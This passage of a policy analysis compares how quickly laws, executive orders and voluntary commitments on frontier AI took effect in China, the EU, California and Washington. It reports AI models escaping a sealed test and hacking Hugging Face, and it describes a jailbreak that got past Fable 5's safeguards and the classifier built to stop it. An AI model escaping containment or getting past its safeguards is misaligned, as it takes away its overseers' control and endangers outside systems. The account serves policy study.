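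The Chinese measures changed what developers released. Companies kept their chatbots in limited testing while they waited for approval, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public only on 31 August. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services. Officials also softened the rules after receiving comments on the draft. The draft would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version requires only that they take effective steps to improve it and exempts tools that aren't offered to the public. The same measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so the process that imposed safety rules in four months imposed censorship just as fast.

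Colorado's legislature was nearly as quick at first, but it left disagreements to resolve before the law took effect. It passed its AI Act, which covers AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, about a month after the bill was introduced in April 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 because they couldn't agree on the changes. Steptoe warned clients in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, written before June 2026, that another revision was possible.

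### The EU AI Act's two timetables

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk and had little to do with frontier developers. After ChatGPT's release, the Council and Parliament agreed on a chapter about general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes this and other changes.

The duties in that chapter applied from 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission was supposed to have a code of practice ready by May to explain how to comply, but published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to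 sign, although the law still applies to it.

These duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. By this measure, the EU was no slower than the American insurance industry, since ISO also took 32 months to publish its insurance exclusions for generative AI. But the Commission's AI Office couldn't fine a developer until August 2026, a year after the duties began. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists that date among those the EU did not postpone.

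The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed more time. In June 2026, Parliament adopted changes that moved the date for most of these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law still includes risk management, data checks and human oversight.

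Raposo (2026), a critic of the act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Companies that had prepared for the original date paid for work that competitors could put off for 16 months, an outcome that lowers *q*. The relief went mainly to companies that sell or use high-risk systems, while frontier developers' duties as makers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

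### California's veto and second attempt

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have limited the release of dangerous models and required developers to disclose how they managed risks. It would also have banned certain deployments, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board (Stanford Law School, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, 2026). Unusually for a state bill, eight of California's members of Congress intervened against it (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

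Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, used them to expand a smaller bill, SB 53, into a transparency bill on 9 July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six months after Wiener expanded it but almost 23 months after he introduced SB 1047.

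Wiener gained that speed by asking for less. In mid-2025, SB 53 still required yearly outside audits, with a delayed start so that the small auditing industry could grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

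SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents and about the risks of models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about any of this. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks, and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

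New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it. In the interim, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

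### What developers changed because of SB 53

Frontier developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces the first published safety policies to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so. Developers also commonly release new models with a system card that describes their tests and limits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers whose system cards already disclosed the required information would count as complying with SB 53's reporting duties.

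The measurable change is therefore modest. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) came out on 19 December, 13 days before the law took effect. According to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework Compliance Era* (2026), OpenAI published a separate compliance framework in May 2026, and both companies now keep a voluntary safety policy alongside the legal document. This split lets a developer promise little in the document that the state can enforce and keep its more ambitious promises in the one that it can rewrite at will.

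The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but readers can check for these omissions in the published frameworks.

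SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho reported that California officials said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

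On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of such incidents, centred on breaking through another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but not every way of losing control of a model.

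SB 53's defenders can reply that the law was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes this case. It describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed. California responded by letting developers design their own safeguards and giving officials the means to check them. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the state learning about incidents, and in July the state learned about the most important one because the company chose to announce it.

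### Congress in December 2026

Congress has moved faster on frontier AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, though it hasn't passed a law on it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). They released a draft on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

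On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

Developers have tried to influence the result. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

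*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were competing by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What it would require |
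|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government staff working inside the companies | Federal safety standards, liability for harm to outsiders and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence before each advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

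Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the government require companies to keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released that outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December.

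Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. Until the other measures took effect, the government could stop a model but might lack the inside testing needed to identify which model to stop.

The Take It Down Act, which targets fake pornography, went from first introduction to signature in 11 months, with almost no opposition in Congress. If sponsors introduced the SAFE AI Act in January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, the president would sign it in December 2027 and most duties would begin in June 2029. The SAFE AI Act would probably face more resistance because it would regulate the country's most valuable companies.

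January also matters because bills expire with each Congress. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again, even if a committee has approved it. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the government's AI Safety Institute into law. The full Senate never voted on that bill, and it lapsed five months later. The Trump administration then renamed the institute and changed its purpose without needing Congress's permission.

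### Legislating in a crisis

The Hugging Face hack has not yet produced a federal law. Four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Congress can act much faster when an attack kills thousands of people. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September.

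Congress managed this partly because officials already had proposals waiting. The Justice Department sent Congress its draft eight days after the attacks, and it included surveillance powers that Congress had rejected in the 1990s. Leaders also cut short the usual scrutiny. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a version with more safeguards, but House leaders replaced it. They introduced the final text on 23 October. The House passed it the next day and the Senate the day after, with one senator voting against it.

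Most of the act gave powers to the government, which could start using them immediately. The duties it placed on businesses took longer to come into force. Banks had to stop dealing with foreign shell banks within 60 days and set up programmes against money laundering within six months. Congress also gave the Treasury a year to bring in rules requiring banks to verify new customers' identities. The Treasury missed that deadline, and banks had until October 2003 to comply, 23 months after the act was signed. A crisis can cut the time it takes to make a decision from years to weeks, but officials still have to write detailed rules and companies have to change their systems.

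The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a response to accounting fraud at large American companies, followed the same pattern. President Bush signed it in July 2002, 35 days after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating billions of dollars. Chief executives had to certify their accounts by the end of August, but audits of internal financial controls, which required companies to change how they kept records, began only with financial years ending in late 2004.

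The haste with which Congress passed the PATRIOT Act harmed civil liberties. The law made it easier for the FBI to demand customer records from phone companies and banks without a judge's approval. The FBI made about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found widespread misuse, including demands for records that the FBI had no authority to obtain.

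From 2006 the government also relied on Section 215, a few paragraphs about business records, to collect details of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents Edward Snowden leaked. A federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection. Congress, which had passed the law in 45 days, ended the collection that November, 14 years after the law passed.

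Legislators had tried to limit this danger by making 16 of the surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended the deadline and then made 14 of the provisions permanent.

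## Executive orders, emergency directives and negotiated commitments

Even after the attacks of 11 September, Congress took 45 days to pass the PATRIOT Act. An official who already has the legal power to act can do so in a day, because the decision needs no vote and often no public comment period. An order addressed to one company also takes effect without waiting for contracts to renew or apps to update, so the notice period and reach time are close to zero.

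Officials can move this fast only because lawmakers have already done the slower work of giving them legal powers. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 under the GDPR, which the EU had spent more than six years bringing into force. The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 under an export-control law that Congress had passed in 2018.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

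On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

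Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials on a call about something else, and they suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but also said that every developer's frontier models were a concern. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

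Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even one living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

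Compliance took less than five hours, compared with the almost 29 hours' notice Amazon had given Parler in 2021. Cloud providers rarely discipline frontier developers, but here a phone call from Amazon led to a shutdown within about a day, without Amazon having to break a contract or lose a customer. It isn't clear that Jassy expected this result.

The government's decision took one day by the shortest reasonable measure, or about two months if counted from Mythos's debut in April. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Anthropic had upset security officials by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the officials had approved.

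Talks in Washington stalled on 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

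### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and without public comment. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

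Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter relied on. A provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A provision of the export regulations allows the government to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals from every country.

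It is harder to say whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. The model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

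Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code written by a model might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

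An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the case could settle much. The weakness of the legal argument for the directive did not slow the shutdown, because Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, and a company facing those complies before it contests the order.

### What Anthropic changed

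Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The company made several promises to the government as well:

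- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find.

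The classifier was a change in practice rather than paperwork, and it took less than three weeks. Its value depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write such code too. Anthropic had an interest in publishing this result, but other companies sell some of these models, and outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

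### What security experts objected to

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. The researchers had found flaws by asking questions that network defenders would ask. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The group, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls, SC Media reported.

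The government saw the facts differently. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly. Officials have not published the evidence behind this view, and Anthropic complained in its 12 June statement that they had presented their evidence only verbally.

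Acting on thin evidence can still be right when the possible harm is large. Suppose a shutdown costs *c* a day, *p* is the chance that a warning is correct, and *h* is the harm per day that attackers could do with the model beyond what they can do with other tools. A shutdown is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* > *c*

If *c* is $20 million and *h* is $1 billion, officials should act when the chance that the jailbreak works is above 2%. But if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, *h* is close to zero, and acting wouldn't justify the cost even if the jailbreak were certain to work. Anthropic's tests help estimate *h*, and it could have run them with the government in a few days. The government's best reply is that a small hole in the filters may be a sign of a larger one. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of attacks, but Anthropic expected that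 somebody eventually would.

R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This holds for software that people can copy, but it is less persuasive for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did for every user in an evening.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The nearest precedent is Italy's order against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The president acted alone under an urgency rule that requires the full board to confirm the decision afterwards, and cited the breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the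 absence of any age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March.

In mid-April the authority published conditions for ChatGPT's return, most due by 30 April. Before restoring the service on 28 April, OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, let Europeans object to the use of their data in training and added an age check. The age check was weak, since existing users only had to click a button to confirm that they were adults, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent. The authority welcomed the changes but still wanted a system that verified users' ages.

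| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR | US export-control law |
| Release to order | Four months | Three days |
| Order to shutdown | About one day | Under five hours |
| Who lost access | Users in Italy | Users worldwide |
| Shutdown to return | 28 days | 19 days |
| Main changes | Privacy notice, right to object to training, age check | New classifier, earlier access for government testers |

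Both orders got a frontier developer to make changes within a month, which few forms of private pressure have done. The Italian authority made its reasons and conditions public, so OpenAI knew what it had to do and other companies could learn from the case. Commerce's letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It set no technical standard for Anthropic to meet, so the two sides had to negotiate one.

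### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump took a much gentler approach in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency applies based on classified tests of hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

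Agencies don't always meet the deadlines in such orders. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that by late April 2026 the Commerce Department was among the agencies that had missed deadlines in Trump's earlier AI orders, in its case for a review of state AI laws. This time, officials went through a draft framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, only three days after the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House said it had no plans to publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

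The review focuses on hacking and release, which leaves gaps. A check that begins a month before release could come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face hack, which began in an internal test.

### Whether developers now need approval

After the Fable shutdown, a person familiar with events told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. On 26 June another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials, according to Mayer Brown. The company called this a short-term step.

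No published rule requires approval. The June executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Sacks had pushed for that language, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. But the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Commerce can therefore run a voluntary review and still send an export-control letter to a developer that ignores the result.

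A developer may legally release a powerful model without asking officials, but calling the arrangement "voluntary" is misleading, because the developer risks losing the product within hours. This happened to Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, two developers in practice could not release or restore their best models until officials consented. Outsiders can't tell whether this has continued, because the framework is secret and neither the companies nor the government has to disclose a request to delay.

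### The September accord

On 29 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Under the main terms, as described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), give its oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review its progress.

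The signatories announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while continuing to oppose federal legislation.

The accord originally had no dates. A government task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, took over the follow-up and had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who had handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is one of the vice chairs. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

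By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by then.

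| Measure | Binding on companies? | Done by early December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Yes, until Commerce lifted it | Anthropic withdrew both models and later restored them | Civil and criminal |
| Review under the June order | No | Officials drafted a framework and showed it to companies | None in the order |
| September accord | No | Six companies signed | None |
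| Dates agreed on 3 December | No | Companies accepted them; the first is 31 December | None |

If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors 93 days after signing. That is much faster than California, which dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill. But complying on paper is easy. A company can meet the December date just by signing a contract. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan points out, and the published dates don't require anyone to act on the findings. The companies also write their own minimum standards.

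A commitment with no penalty attached can still have some force if the government could take harsher action against the company. Anthropic offered its June commitments while Commerce was holding back the company's best product, and it has reason to keep them as long as Commerce could send another export-control letter. The September signatories also know that Commerce could do this. The threat is much weaker for safety measures inside a company, because officials can see a public release but may never learn that an oversight team lacks authority. An export-control letter is also a poor response to a company's failure to hire an auditor.

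### The costs of speed

Lutnick's letter affected many more people than its purpose required. Officials were worried about foreign attackers, but Anthropic had to cut off a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. American security teams lost access to it too. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

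The suspension also affected other businesses. A company could have built Fable into its sales or coding software without its staff choosing the model by name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised such companies to trace every connection and be ready to switch models. A slower process could have given them a few days to do that.

The order's timing also raised doubts about fairness. The same administration had blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The official may be right. Weaker models could reproduce the flaws in Amazon's report,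 but Mythos could do much more than those examples showed. Still, there was no agreed threshold, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that the order was "not based on any formal testing process".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had made a similar proposal days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein also argues that Congress should set the standards if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off. Several bills before Congress would create such a power, but none had passed by early December.

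### How easily a president can undo it

Executive action can be reversed as quickly as it is taken. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order had lasted less than 15 months, and revoking it required no vote or court ruling.

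Some of the work survived at the AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. An agency with staff and working relationships is harder to replace than a reporting duty, although a new administration can change the agency's purpose.

A president who cancels a predecessor's rule may also need it later. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, putting the weights of the most advanced models on the export-control list. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, when officials wanted to restrict Fable, they no longer had a control category written for AI models, so Lutnick had to rely on a provision about foreign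 military intelligence.

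## Private oversight that needs a law first

A president can stop an AI model within hours, but officials may have no agreed test for deciding which models to stop. Several proposals would let private specialists design and run such tests, while a government decides what the tests must achieve and who may run them. The specialists could change their methods without waiting for a legislature, but they couldn't start until a legislature had passed a law and an agency had set up a licensing system.

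### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in existing approaches. Legislators and agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn a goal such as safety into requirements for an AI system. Companies have that knowledge, but voters can't hold them to account for value judgments, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent payments, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete for their business. The government audits the regulators to check that they still achieve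 the outcome.

A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI's decisions. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and that public agencies are unlikely to build them. They also expect private regulators to hold licences in several countries, which could agree to recognise each other's tests. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.

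### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which AI developers could opt in to oversight by a private body authorised by the government. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) that arise when customers misuse its models. Developers that did not opt in would still face the ordinary risk of being sued.

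Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a legal threshold that covers only the frontier today will cover many ordinary models later. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

The offer attracts only developers that fear being sued. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* points out that developers would have less reason to join if legislators made liability more predictable and reasonable. It adds that developers who expect their next model to transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit that would take years. The private body couldn't stop them from releasing the model.

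### What happened to California's SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the first bill of this kind, SB 813, on 21 February 2025. Its sponsor was Fathom, the nonprofit that also paid for the CSIS paper on insurance and had Ball as a fellow. Fathom hoped to become one of the private overseers itself, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

Under the original bill, the state attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI products. Certification would have protected the developer and anyone using the product from claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would have had no claim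 against the company or the developer.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace this shield with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overturn with evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee still held the bill back in May, and it didn't move again until January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that, to pass the bill, McNerney gave up the presumption in January and a planned state commission in August. The January version would have had the commission choose the overseers, and the final version gives its work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 39 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

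The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls the overseers independent verification organisations (IVOs). No developer has to hire one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers who represent consumers told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence, so the law may add little to the benefit a developer gets from an audit.

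A hypothetical example shows how much the incentive to get certified has shrunk. A developer expects to pay $50 million a year in injury claims, and certification would cost it $10 million a year. A full shield against those claims would save it $50 million. A presumption that defeated half the claims would save it $25 million. An audit report that defeated only one claim in ten would save it $5 million, which is less than certification costs, so the developer would be better off uncertified.

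### From a signed law to the first assessment

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, after consulting working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

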